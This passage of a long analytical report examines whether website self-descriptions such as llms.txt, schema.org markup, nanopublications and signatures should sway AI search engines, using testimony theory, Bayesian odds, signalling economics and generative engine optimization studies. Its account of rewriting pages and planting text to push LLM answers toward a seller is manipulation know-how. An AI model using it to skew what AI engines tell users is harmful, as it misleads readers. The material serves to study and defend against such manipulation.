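Combining these rates into a single estimate of how many sites reach a model this way would be a mistake. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* points out that the studies of publication and requests use different samples and units. Linehan's two figures can be combined, and they imply that under 1% of her domains had a file that anything fetched that month. But applying her 97% to Common Crawl's hosts would be a guess.

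The SEO company SE Ranking compared 300,000 domains and found no connection between having an llms.txt file and how often AI systems cited the site, according to Search Engine Journal. Sites that publish llms.txt differ from other sites in many ways, so this comparison could hide a small effect. But AI systems fetched almost none of the files in Linehan's data, and a file that no AI system fetches cannot have any effect.

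### What the AI companies say

Google says site owners don't need llms.txt or any other special file to appear in Google Search, including its AI features, because Search doesn't use these files. Google may still crawl and index llms.txt, but gives it no special treatment.

Another part of Google is more encouraging. Lighthouse, a Chrome tool that tests websites, now checks for the file. Google's documentation for this check, *llms.txt*, warns that without the file agents may spend more time working out how a site is organised, but it also describes the file as optional. Lighthouse reports a problem only if the server returns an error, and marks a missing file as "not applicable".

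John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google, explained the apparent contradiction by saying that llms.txt is "not done for search". He called it a "temporary crutch" that might save coding tools some tokens, Search Engine Journal reports. In 2025 he had compared it to the keywords meta tag, an old label that site owners used to list the subjects of their own pages, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI and Anthropic explain on their crawler pages how robots.txt controls access, but neither page mentions llms.txt, so it is unclear whether their systems ever use the file. Hoverify's *llms.txt* reports that Anthropic recommends the file in guidance on writing for agents, and all three companies publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation. A site owner can reasonably conclude that the companies find the format useful for documentation, but none of them has promised to read other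 sites' files or believe their contents.

### Marking up one claim

An llms.txt file describes a whole site or section. A structured claim is a single assertion in a fixed machine-readable form, usually with fields for its evidence and origin. Schema.org, which the large search engines founded together, is the most widely used vocabulary for labelling web pages. Its labels are usually in the page's code, where visitors don't see them.

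Fact-checkers use a schema.org type called ClaimReview. Suppose the manufacturer advertises that the K2 removes 99% of the lead in tap water, and an invented consumer magazine, Household Tests, checks this. The magazine could publish its verdict with these fields:

| Field | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | "The K2 removes 99% of lead" | Whether this matches what the manufacturer wrote |
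| itemReviewed | A claim by Brook Filters, with the address of the page where it appeared | Whether that page makes the claim |
| author | Household Tests | Whether the record is on the magazine's own site |
| datePublished | 4 May 2026 | Whether an archive had a copy by then |
| reviewRating | 2 out of 5, "Exaggerated" | Whether the full review supports the rating |
| url | The address of the full review | Whether the review exists |

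The first two fields are easy to check because they describe something the manufacturer published. The claim's rating, two out of five, is the magazine's judgement. The reasons for it are in the linked article, so a program that reads only the fields won't have them.

The format doesn't guarantee that the reviewer is independent either. The manufacturer could publish a ClaimReview of her own advertisement, with a rating of five out of five and an impressive name in the author field, and every field would be valid. To catch this, a reader would have to notice that the record is on her own website, or that the supposed reviewer has never mentioned the review.

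Author markup has the same weakness. With schema.org's vocabulary, a site can name an article's author, add a job title and an employer, and use the sameAs field to link to other pages about that person. Readers have only the site owner's word for the job title. The same is true of a link to a famous toxicologist's university profile, unless the profile links back to the article.

### Nanopublications

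A nanopublication is a small record of one assertion, a format that researchers developed for scientific results. It consists of an assertion, its provenance and publication information. If an invented body, North Laboratory, measured how much lead the K2 removes, the record might contain:

- **Assertion:** the K2 filter removes 92% of lead from water containing 50 micrograms per litre.
- **Provenance:** the figure comes from the laboratory's test report 114, which describes measurements on three filters in March 2026.
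- **Publication information:** Ana Ruiz created this record on 4 May 2026 and allows anyone to reuse it.

In the actual format, each part consists of short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and most of the names are web identifiers. Software can therefore collect every statement about the K2 without interpreting prose.

Separating provenance from publication information lets a reader check for two different errors. The laboratory may have tested the filters badly, or Ruiz may have copied 29% as 92%. A reader can find the copying error by opening the report, but has to examine the laboratory's method or repeat the test to find the testing error.

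Recorded provenance also helps a reader count evidence correctly. Ten websites stating that the K2 removes 92% of lead may look like ten sources, but if their records all list test report 114 as the origin, there was only one test. This works only when publishers fill in the field honestly, since someone who wants to fake agreement can invent a separate report for each site.

Many nanopublications have an identifier that includes a hash, a short code that software computes from the content. Changing a single digit of the 92% would produce a different hash, so anyone who cited the original would notice that the record no longer matched its identifier. But a matching hash doesn't show that the original assertion was true.

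### What a signature proves

A hash shows that content hasn't changed, but not who published it. A digital signature can add that. The main standard for media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works as follows:

1. The program that creates or edits a photo, video or document records statements about it, such as the date, the device and any edits.
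2. The program computes a hash of the content and bundles it with those statements.
3. It signs the bundle with a secret key. A certificate connects the matching public key to a person, company or device.
4. The reader's software computes the hash again, uses the public key to check the signature, and looks up whether it trusts the organisation that issued the certificate.

Suppose the manufacturer signs a photo of a test meter showing no lead in a glass of filtered water. The signature proves that someone with her key signed the photo and the statements attached to it, and that nobody has altered either since. It doesn't prove that the water contained any lead before she filtered it, that the meter worked, or that the date she entered is right.

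Anyone can create a key and a certificate bearing the name "North Laboratory". The signature therefore also identifies the signer only if the certificate's issuer checked who was asking and the reader has reason to trust that issuer. Even then, the certificate doesn't show that the signer is competent.

A missing signature proves very little. Most honest content has none, and many programs remove such data when they resize or convert a file.

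Signatures add little to an ordinary web page, since the engine has already verified the page's address by fetching it. They become useful when the text is copied elsewhere, for example when another site republishes the laboratory's report. The engine could then confirm that the laboratory issued the text without relying on the site that hosts the copy.

### Does markup reach the model?

A model can use a page's labels and signatures only if they survive text extraction. An engine that keeps only the visible text loses the labels in the page's code. A signature is even easier to lose, because it covers an exact sequence of data, and extracting a passage changes that sequence. The engine would have to check the signature before extracting the text, then add the result to the model's context.

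Google tells site owners that its AI features don't require structured data and that no special schema.org markup exists for them. It recommends keeping structured data for ordinary search, where it can make a page eligible for more detailed listings. A page without markup can therefore appear in Google's AI answers, but markup might still affect what those answers contain.

Researchers could test whether markup reaches a model by putting a harmless invented detail, such as the name of a fictional product's designer, only in a page's markup and then asking assistants about it. A correct answer would show that the markup had reached the model. To test whether models give markup any weight, researchers could compare pairs of pages with the same visible text, where only one page has markup that names an expert author. If assistants repeated claims from the marked-up pages more often, they would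 be responding to the author's description of herself, since the evidence on both pages would be identical.

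## What theory says a self-description is worth

An author who writes "reviewed by a toxicologist" on her page asks readers to take her word for it. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and they have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when a hearer should accept it. Economists have studied what happens to a statement's value once people can profit from making it.

### When to take someone's word

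Both sides of the philosophical debate over testimony accept that people can't do without it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". The two sides disagree about what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Hume and more recently Elizabeth Fricker required positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons could not rest on testimony. Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady held that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid called this right to trust the principle of credulity (*Social Epistemology*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

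Each view has an awkward consequence. Fricker objects that Reid's view would justify a reader in believing an unknown blogger on an arbitrary website simply because she knows nothing against him. Hume's view requires a reader who checks Alice's word against Bill's to check Bill's against someone else's, and she may never reach a claim she can confirm without relying on anyone's word. That regress is especially bad for a language model, which can redo a calculation or run a program but can't test a glass of water, and which learned almost everything it knows from other people's text.

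The disagreement between Reid and Fricker matters less for commercial pages. An author's financial interest is a reason to doubt her, so Reid's presumption of trust no longer applies to what she writes about her own product. The two views do differ on whether to trust an anonymous page with no visible motive. Reid defended trust partly on the ground that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth. That is little reason to trust text that software filled in from a template, so Fricker's demand for a positive reason looks safer for anonymous pages.

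A reader can apply that demand topic by topic. Fricker argued that testimony isn't one uniform source, because the same friends may be reliable about the music they like and unreliable about politics. Likewise, the water filter manufacturer is more reliable about the K2's cartridges than about how good the K2 is.

Some philosophers think that when a friend tells you something, she vouches for it, and her vouching itself justifies your belief. The encyclopedia entry describes an objection in which Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend assured only you, yet Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. If so, "we guarantee these results" supports a page's claims only as evidence. It may be some evidence, for instance if a false guarantee would expose the author to a lawsuit.

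### What an argument leaves to trust

Suppose the manufacturer offers an argument instead. The tap water in an old house contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre. The K2 removes 92% of it, which leaves 4 micrograms. The local limit is 5, so the filtered water meets it. Any reader can check that 8% of 50 is 4 and that 4 is less than 5, whoever wrote the page, so a label such as "expert-reviewed" adds nothing to these steps.

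The premises are harder to check. The 92% is a measurement, and the reader has only the author's word for it unless someone else repeats the test. The limit is cited, so she can look it up, but she then relies on whoever published it. Omissions are the hardest to check, because every sentence on the page may be true whether or not something was left out. Suppose a laboratory test always passes a good filter and passes a useless one 5% of the time. A pass is then 20 times as likely for a good filter as for a useless one. If manufacturers can run 20 tests and publish only the best, 64% of useless filters will also have a pass to show, and a published pass is only about 1.6 times as likely for a good filter.

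Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that science depends on other people's word too. An argument therefore still requires trust, but only in a few specific statements, some of which the reader can check elsewhere.

Readers can learn from an author who isn't sincere. In one of the encyclopedia entry's examples, a creationist teacher gives an accurate textbook lesson on human evolution without believing it, and her pupils still seem to learn the truth. The statements only need to follow the facts, so a manufacturer with a strong motive to exaggerate can still pass on a laboratory's figure correctly.

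### Putting a number on a label

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) sets out the Bayesian definitions. Evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. The older models tested in the paper, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did not follow these definitions consistently, but the definitions still provide a standard for any reader.

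The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign appears when a claim is true divided by how often it appears when the claim is false:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose 80% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones have a "verified" label. Seeing the label then multiplies the odds that a page is accurate by 4. A reader who gave the page an even chance should now give it odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If only one page in ten on the subject is accurate, the same label raises the probability to 31%.

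In the next table, the label stays on 80% of accurate pages while a growing share of inaccurate pages carry it too. In each case, the reader starts by assuming a 50% chance that the page is accurate.

| Inaccurate pages with the label | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a labelled page is accurate | Chance that an unlabelled page is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
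| 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the label has the same wording but is irrelevant to whether the page is accurate. A model that learned the first row's pattern from old web pages would still put the probability that a labelled page is accurate at 80%. The ratio can also drop below 1. If accurate authors lose interest in the label and only 40% keep it, while 80% of inaccurate pages have it, seeing the label should lower the probability to 33%.

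### Agreement and copying

Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence than a label, provided the sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources would make a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 2. If all three make the claim independently, the ratios multiply to 8, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. If two of them copied the third, the ratio is still 2 and the probability rises only to 67%.

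Readers seldom know which of these they are looking at. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the pages copied one original. Three pages that agree then raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 85%, and five raise it to 88%, but 20 raise it only to 69%. Even if the claim were true, 20 independent sources of this quality would all make it only about 1% of the time, so unanimity mostly suggests copying. The calculation assumes that the reader would have seen any pages that disagreed, but a search engine that retrieves pages because they resemble the query may not show them.

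Seeing each source's evidence also helps. The encyclopedia entry imagines two detectives who both report that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has evidence against Steph and the other has evidence against Seth. Their evidence reveals that at least one detective has the wrong thief, but a reader who sees only their shared conclusion would count two witnesses for it.

### When reliability is unknown

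These calculations take the ratios as given, but a reader often has no idea how reliable a source is. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model for this situation in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and makes the claim with a fixed probability a whatever the facts are. If r is the reader's initial probability that the source is reliable, the claim has a likelihood ratio of

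(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a).

For a source with an even chance of being reliable, the ratio is 11 if an unreliable source would rarely make the claim (a = 0.1) and 2 if it would always make it (a = 1). Unreliable sellers nearly always praise their own products, so the ratio for self-praise should be close to 2.

The claim also changes what the reader should think of the source. If a = 0.5 and the claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, one report raises that chance to about 3% and lowers the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 2%. If the claim starts at 50% and two independent sources make it, its probability rises to 90% and each source's chance of being reliable rises to 60%. Independent agreement can therefore justify more trust in a source, but a source's own statement that it is reliable justifies no more trust if unreliable sources all make the same statement.

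### Why labels lose their value

Writers of inaccurate pages copy a label when doing so is free and benefits them. Economists call communication that takes no effort or money "cheap talk", and Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), notes for an MIT course, summarises what it can achieve. There is always an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone) where the receiver ignores the message. This is the only possible outcome if the sender wants a "yes" whatever the truth, but full honesty is also possible if both want the same thing.

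*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the cases in between, where the sender can convey only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a filter's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too high. She can credibly convey only whether the quality is above or below 0.3, and the reader then estimates 0.65 or 0.15. A manufacturer whose filter is exactly at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by sending the wrong message. Finer grades would fail because manufacturers would claim the next one up. If she wants an overestimate of 0.25 or more, she can convey nothing.

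A signal can remain informative if it is harder for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones. The economist Michael Spence described this condition in 1973, and Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, restate it as a requirement that better senders find it easier to strengthen the signal. Suppose a certification mark brings in $20,000 of sales. The maker of a good filter can pass the test for $5,000, while the maker of a poor one would have to spend $50,000 on specially built samples. Only the first will apply. If any applicant could instead buy the mark for $5,000, both makers would buy it, and it would not show buyers which filter was better.

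A signal can also become easier to produce. A long, fluent article with many references used to take knowledge and effort to write, but a language model can now produce one in seconds, whether or not its contents are true. Polish is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge and effort than it used to be.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting candidates. A player called Contestant may then alter his features, but does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once it uses the number of books in admissions, parents can fill their attics with unread books.

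Jury can sometimes compensate by setting a higher threshold. Suppose the school wants families who naturally own at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books. If the school requires 149, a family with 100 will buy the other 49, while a family with 99 would need 50 and won't bother. The school admits the right families, although some of them had to buy books just to get in. A higher threshold can't help when the label is free, because an author who can type "reviewed by one expert" can just as easily type "reviewed by twelve".

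Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to set a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming it has a simple structure, like the price of books. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. With more complicated costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the same is true of finding rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. Secrecy is a weak alternative because outsiders can often work out a rule by watching which candidates succeed.

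A reader doesn't have to choose between accepting a signal and rejecting it. Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight it should get, and a website's text and metadata are among their examples. In their model the signal is the site's true relevance plus a boost from manipulation, and the boost grows with the weight w that the search engine gives the signal. If relevance and skill at manipulation are unrelated, the model implies an average squared error, relative to ignoring the signal, of

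(1 − w)² + kw⁴,

where k is larger when sites can manipulate the signal more easily and differ more in how much they do so. The first term is the cost of using too little of the signal, and the second is the damage from manipulation. With k at 0.87, full weight gives an error of 0.87. An engine that keeps re-estimating the right weight from fresh data settles at 0.7, with an error of 0.30. Committing to a weight of about 0.6 does slightly better, at 0.27, because sites then manipulate less. If k were 100, the best weight would be only about 0.16.

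Keeping to the lower weight is hard because the signal becomes more informative once sites manipulate less. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, new data would justify a weight of 0.75 for an engine that had set it at 0.6. The operator of an engine with many competitors would be tempted to raise the weight for the short-term gain.

### The keywords tag

The keywords meta tag, to which Google's John Mueller compared llms.txt, was an earlier way for websites to describe themselves. Google (2009) explained in a September blog post that its web ranking ignored the tag because of past abuse. The post gives the example of a site owner who copies words from a competitor's tag and adds her company's name to his own. The competitor needn't worry, because the tag has no effect on ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Use The Meta Keywords Tag For Rankings?* (2023) found the same rule still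 in Google's documentation.

Google still used some self-descriptions. It used the description tag for the short extracts under search results, and its Search Appliance, which organisations bought to search their own documents, could match meta tags. Labels remained useful there, probably because employees have little to gain by mislabelling the reports they file.

The writer Cory Doctorow had predicted the general problem eight years earlier in *Metacrap* (2001), which lists seven obstacles to reliable metadata. The first is that people lie when they compete for attention. Several of the others apply to honest authors too. People are careless. Doctorow found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", even though misspelled listings attract fewer bids. People also misjudge themselves. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log what they watched, the families reported a lot of educational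 television, but boxes that recorded the channel showed something quite different.

Even the choice of fields isn't neutral. Doctorow imagines one washing machine manufacturer who would put energy consumption first and another who would put colour first. In a structured claim, an author can likewise fill in every field truthfully and still leave out the measurement that matters.

Doctorow preferred metadata that nobody creates in order to be found, such as the links Google counted to estimate how many other authors valued a page. Links stayed more reliable than keywords because they normally require another person's cooperation. But once rankings depended on links, site owners began to trade and fake them. Observed metadata can therefore become unreliable too, though this happens more slowly when each false link takes money or effort to create.

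### When every seller can manipulate

A false label is most tempting when competitors might use one too. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma among sellers who plant manipulative text for models, in which each seller gains by doing it but all lose when everyone does.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, asks whether sellers might restrain themselves because they meet again and again. Two sellers split a market equally as long as neither manipulates the engine. An attack costs a share c of the market's value and succeeds with probability p. If both attacks succeed, the answers get worse and the market shrinks to a fraction v of its value. If either seller ever attacks, both attack from then on. Restraint lasts only if

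d ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − v)p²),

where d is how much a seller values the next period's profit compared with this one's. With p at 0.8, c at 0.1 and v at 0.4, the sellers must value next period's profit at 51% or more of today's. Doubling the cost lowers this to 34%, so expensive attacks make restraint easier.

Typing a false label takes almost no effort, so c can be set to zero in the formula. A defence that cuts the success rate of attacks from 80% to 40% then raises the required value of d from 68% to 81%. Permanent mutual attack is less of a threat when attacks are weak, because it does less damage. The defence therefore makes sellers more willing to attack, even though each attack is less likely to work.

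Hu also finds "futile defense regions", where capping the success rate of attacks changes nothing. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to mount, the most profitable one may be well below full strength. With v at 0.4, a cost that doesn't depend on strength, and sellers who value the next period 60% as much as the current one, the most profitable attack succeeds about 56% of the time, so a 70% cap would have no effect. These results assume that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. Real sellers see only rankings and citations, which should make restraint even harder.

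*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who gain from being cited and lose something as their pages drift from what they originally wanted to write. If the engine gives all the credit to the page closest to its answer, there may be no stable outcome, and publishers can keep revising forever. Among the rules the paper studies, only a narrow family in which credit depends linearly on closeness guarantees that revisions stop. In simulations, however, stable rules sometimes left publishers and users worse off than unstable ones. If revisions continue, a likelihood ratio measured last year may already be out of date.

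*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) adds an engine that can penalise pages for features associated with manipulation. The analysis shows that these penalties are weak because good pages can share the same features, so a penalty also suppresses good evidence. Clear headings and confident prose are examples. The more often good pages share these features, the less the engine should penalise them, and past a certain overlap the best penalty is zero.

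They then tried rewarding authors for making checkable facts more prominent, while penalizing suspicious edits. A page about earphones earned credit for highlighting their eight-hour battery life but not for calling them "expert-recommended". In simulations with three benchmarks and three models, using both had the highest combined score for undoing manipulation and preserving honest exposure. The reward alone failed because authors exploited it.

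In other tests, Xu and colleagues found that signals of authority and attribution were mostly unverifiable, so rewarding them would have encouraged authors to make up sources. When authors could create their own supporting pages, many fabricated claims went undetected. The researchers therefore checked each rewrite only against the page's earlier version. This can catch a battery life figure added in the rewrite, but not one that was false from the start.

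### When a self-description keeps its value

A false self-description can lose its author more money than it earns. Suppose a false "certified" label would earn a manufacturer $2,000, but she has a 5% chance of getting caught and paying $100,000 in fines and lost business. Her expected loss is $5,000, so she is better off without the label, and a reader who knows this can give the label some weight. An anonymous seller who can reopen under a new name faces no such loss. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that as senders lose less by misreporting, communication approaches pure cheap talk. Many people also dislike lying even when it would pay, but this doesn't matter if software adds the label to every page.

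False claims are easier to detect when they are specific. A reader can't look up "reviewed by experts", but can ask a named toxicologist whether she did the review on the date given. Only a few readers need to check, as long as the author would then lose more than they gain by making a false claim.

When claims can be checked, readers can also learn from silence. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with models by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. If readers assume that a manufacturer who hides her test result has an average one, everyone with an above-average result will publish. The average among those who remain silent then drops, so the best of them publish too, and this repeats until only those with the worst results are left, who have nothing to gain by publishing. This works when testing and publishing cost little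 and readers know that a result exists.

Sometimes a lie would bring no benefit. The manufacturer gains nothing by misstating which language her page is in. If she earned the same on two filters, she would also gain little by steering a customer to the wrong one. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller with two products raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds by truthfully telling a buyer which is better. If one product earned a higher profit, the seller would have a reason to lie.

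Admissions against the author's interest are the clearest case of a self-description worth believing. A manufacturer who writes that the K2 doesn't remove fluoride is probably right, because hardly anyone would invent a fault in their own product. The admission is weaker evidence that the rest of the page is true. It would be weaker still if models began to treat such admissions as a sign of honesty, since authors could then add a harmless one to every page.

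## Experiments that rewrite a page already in front of the model

Most experiments on generative engine optimization leave out the search. Researchers give a model a question and a fixed set of retrieved pages, and have it write an answer from them. They then rewrite one page, keep it in the same position and have the model answer again. Models word their answers differently each time, so the researchers repeat this over many questions and average the difference. Since only the page has changed, a consistent difference must come from the rewriting.

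This design isolates the effect of the text well, but it can't show whether the engine would still find the rewritten page, or whether anyone would click on it. It also usually tests one author at a time. If an answer gives one page more space, the others get less, so a rewrite that helps one author may not help when every author uses it.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. They can count how many of the answer's words draw on a page, note how early the answer cites it, or check whether the answer reaches a different conclusion. A rewrite can change one of these without changing the others, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

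### Where "up to 40%" comes from

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 1,000 test questions. For each question they picked one page at random and had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in nine different ways. Their main measure is the page's share of the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more:

score = sum of (words in the sentence × e^(−p/n)) / words in the answer

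The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, where p is a sentence's position and n is the number of sentences in the answer. In an answer of ten sentences, a word in the first counts about two and a half times as much as a word in the last. Aggarwal and colleagues scaled the scores of the five pages to add up to 100, so an average page gets 20. They also had GPT-3.5 rate each page's presence in the answer on seven qualities, such as its influence and how likely a user is to click on it.

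| Rewrite | Share of the answer | GPT-3.5's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7 | 20.2 |

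The last row is keyword stuffing, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines. It scored below the unchanged page in this table, but the two tied at 19.8 in a table of results from five repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude that keyword stuffing didn't help than that it hurt.

Adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2, a relative increase of 41%. Marketers turned this into a promise that GEO makes a site up to 40% more visible, but the figure measures how much of an answer a page fills once the engine has retrieved it. The engine retrieved the water filter page for only eight of 1,000 users, so quotations could make a difference only in those eight answers.

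Nobody in the experiment clicked on anything either. Martinez found hardly any studies that measured visits. In one of them, by Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), ChatGPT sent 5.7 times as many visitors to a website after its owners adapted some pages for AI assistants. But visits to the pages they hadn't changed also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. An analysis that allowed for this growth estimated that the changes increased visits 1.82-fold, but a check using false start dates couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.16).

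The 2023 experiment didn't require the added material to be true. GPT-3.5 inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" into a page about whether robots should replace human workers. The claim had no source and it was unclear what had increased by 70%, but the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. An author with a real measurement could have made the same kind of edit, and the experiment can't show whether the model would have treated that edit differently.

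Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page cited sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. They saw this as an opportunity for small websites. But percentages exaggerate gains from a low starting point. If the top page had filled 35% of the answer and the fifth 8%, these changes would leave them with about 24% and 17%. Averaging percentages over many questions can also show a gain when a page's average share hasn't changed. A page that goes from 5% to 10% in one answer and from 10% to 5% in another has an average change of +25%.

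The result may not be good for readers. If Google ranked the fifth page lower because it was less reliable, the rewriting moved the answer towards a worse source without improving the evidence on any page.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial generative engine, uploading the pages as files. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1. Citing sources moved the two measures in opposite directions, raising the share to 26.8 but lowering the rating from 24.7 to 19.0.

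### When the model has to take a side

An answer can draw heavily on a page and still reject its claim, so Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, measured which side the model took. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to find real web passages on both sides. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and was told to use only the information in those passages. A passage's win rate is the percentage of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer. They tested each passage against at least five opponents and showed each pair in both orders.

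The study tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant. To see what caused a passage to win, it used Claude Instant to edit the "yes" passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that made the passage look more relevant to the question raised it. One of the most effective edits added a sentence at the top saying which question the text was about.

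That sentence contains no evidence. Authors on either side can add it equally easily, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't affect the verdict. A model has good reason to read relevant passages, but relevance does little to show that they are true.

For some questions, though, the two passages didn't really conflict. For "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", one passage said that some species live there, and the other listed places in the United States where coral snakes live. A sensible reader would follow the passage that addresses the question.

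The added references had little effect on the models. A careful reader would have given them little weight too, because Claude Instant had added them and the models had no way to look them up. Wan and colleagues nevertheless see the result as a gap between the models' judgement and people's. The experiment didn't test whether models would respond to a reference that they could open and check.

The researchers also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages won. An author who asks a chatbot what kind of writing persuades it may therefore get an answer that doesn't match its behaviour.

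### Do the gains carry over?

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested Aggarwal's kinds of rewriting on about 1,900 queries in six fields. Three fields were product recommendations (Amazon goods, video games and books), and the other three were questions about general facts, news and debates. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten it. They also tested a rewrite that combined the other methods, and adding a Markdown summary modelled on llms.txt to the top of the page.

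When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three of 54 combinations of method and field gave a statistically significant improvement. (The paper gives the total as 54, but its results table has 60.) The summary moved Amazon products up by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved Amazon products up by 0.18. No method gave a significant improvement for question answering, or in any field when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers.

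Adding statistics, one of the best methods in 2023, moved pages down by 0.53 places on general questions and 0.80 on debates. A page's position in the context mattered far more than any rewrite. Moving a page to the top of the list the model read raised it 2.77 places for Amazon products and 0.87 for general questions.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with Aggarwal's 2023 results to different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. That is reasonable, but they also say that Aggarwal's scores generally fell once position was taken into account, which the 2023 table doesn't support. For added quotations, the position-adjusted share rose from 19.3 to 27.2, nearly as much as the plain word share, which rose from 19.5 to 27.8.

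GPT-4o-mini may also be a poor rewriter. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, collected 13,746 shopping requests based on Reddit posts and matched each with ten Amazon listings. They gave seven models the same one-sentence prompt to improve a product description so that a language model would rank it higher. Five other models then ranked the ten products, in 2,000 tests each. Descriptions rewritten by GPT-5 rose by 0.56 places on average and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.57, while those by GPT-4o-mini fell by 0.36. The methods in *C-SEO Bench* may therefore have failed partly because GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting.

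The effect also depended on the ranking model. Averaged over the seven rewriters, descriptions rose 0.64 places when Llama 4 Maverick ranked them, but hardly moved when GPT-5 (−0.03) or Gemini 3 Flash (+0.02) did. This suggests that a rewriting technique that works on one model may fail on another, though five models from different companies are too few to show that stronger models resist rewriting.

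Bagga and colleagues then tried 15 more specific prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request, which barely changed the ranking with GPT-4.1 (−0.03 places). The best prompt, which asked for the description to be formatted like a language model's output, improved the ranking by only 0.14 places. Using software to repeatedly revise the prompts based on the resulting rankings worked much better than any of the 15. The revised prompts ended up similar even when they had different starting points, so there may be a general style that models rank higher.

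The most detailed comparison of individual features is a factorial experiment by Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), which varied 18 features in combination to separate their effects. They ran 252,000 trials with six models, showing the model two documents each time. According to Martinez, a document's relevance to the question and its position in the context had the most influence on whether the model cited it first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone had little effect. A model that favours recent dates may be relying on a document's own description of itself.

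Rivals can copy whatever works. When Puerto and colleagues let more of the ten sellers use the llms.txt-style summary, the average gain shrank, and it approached zero when all ten used it. This is mostly because ten products can't all move up a list. Each seller would still have a reason to keep her summary, since removing it while the others kept theirs could lower her product's rank.

### When the engine has to find the page again

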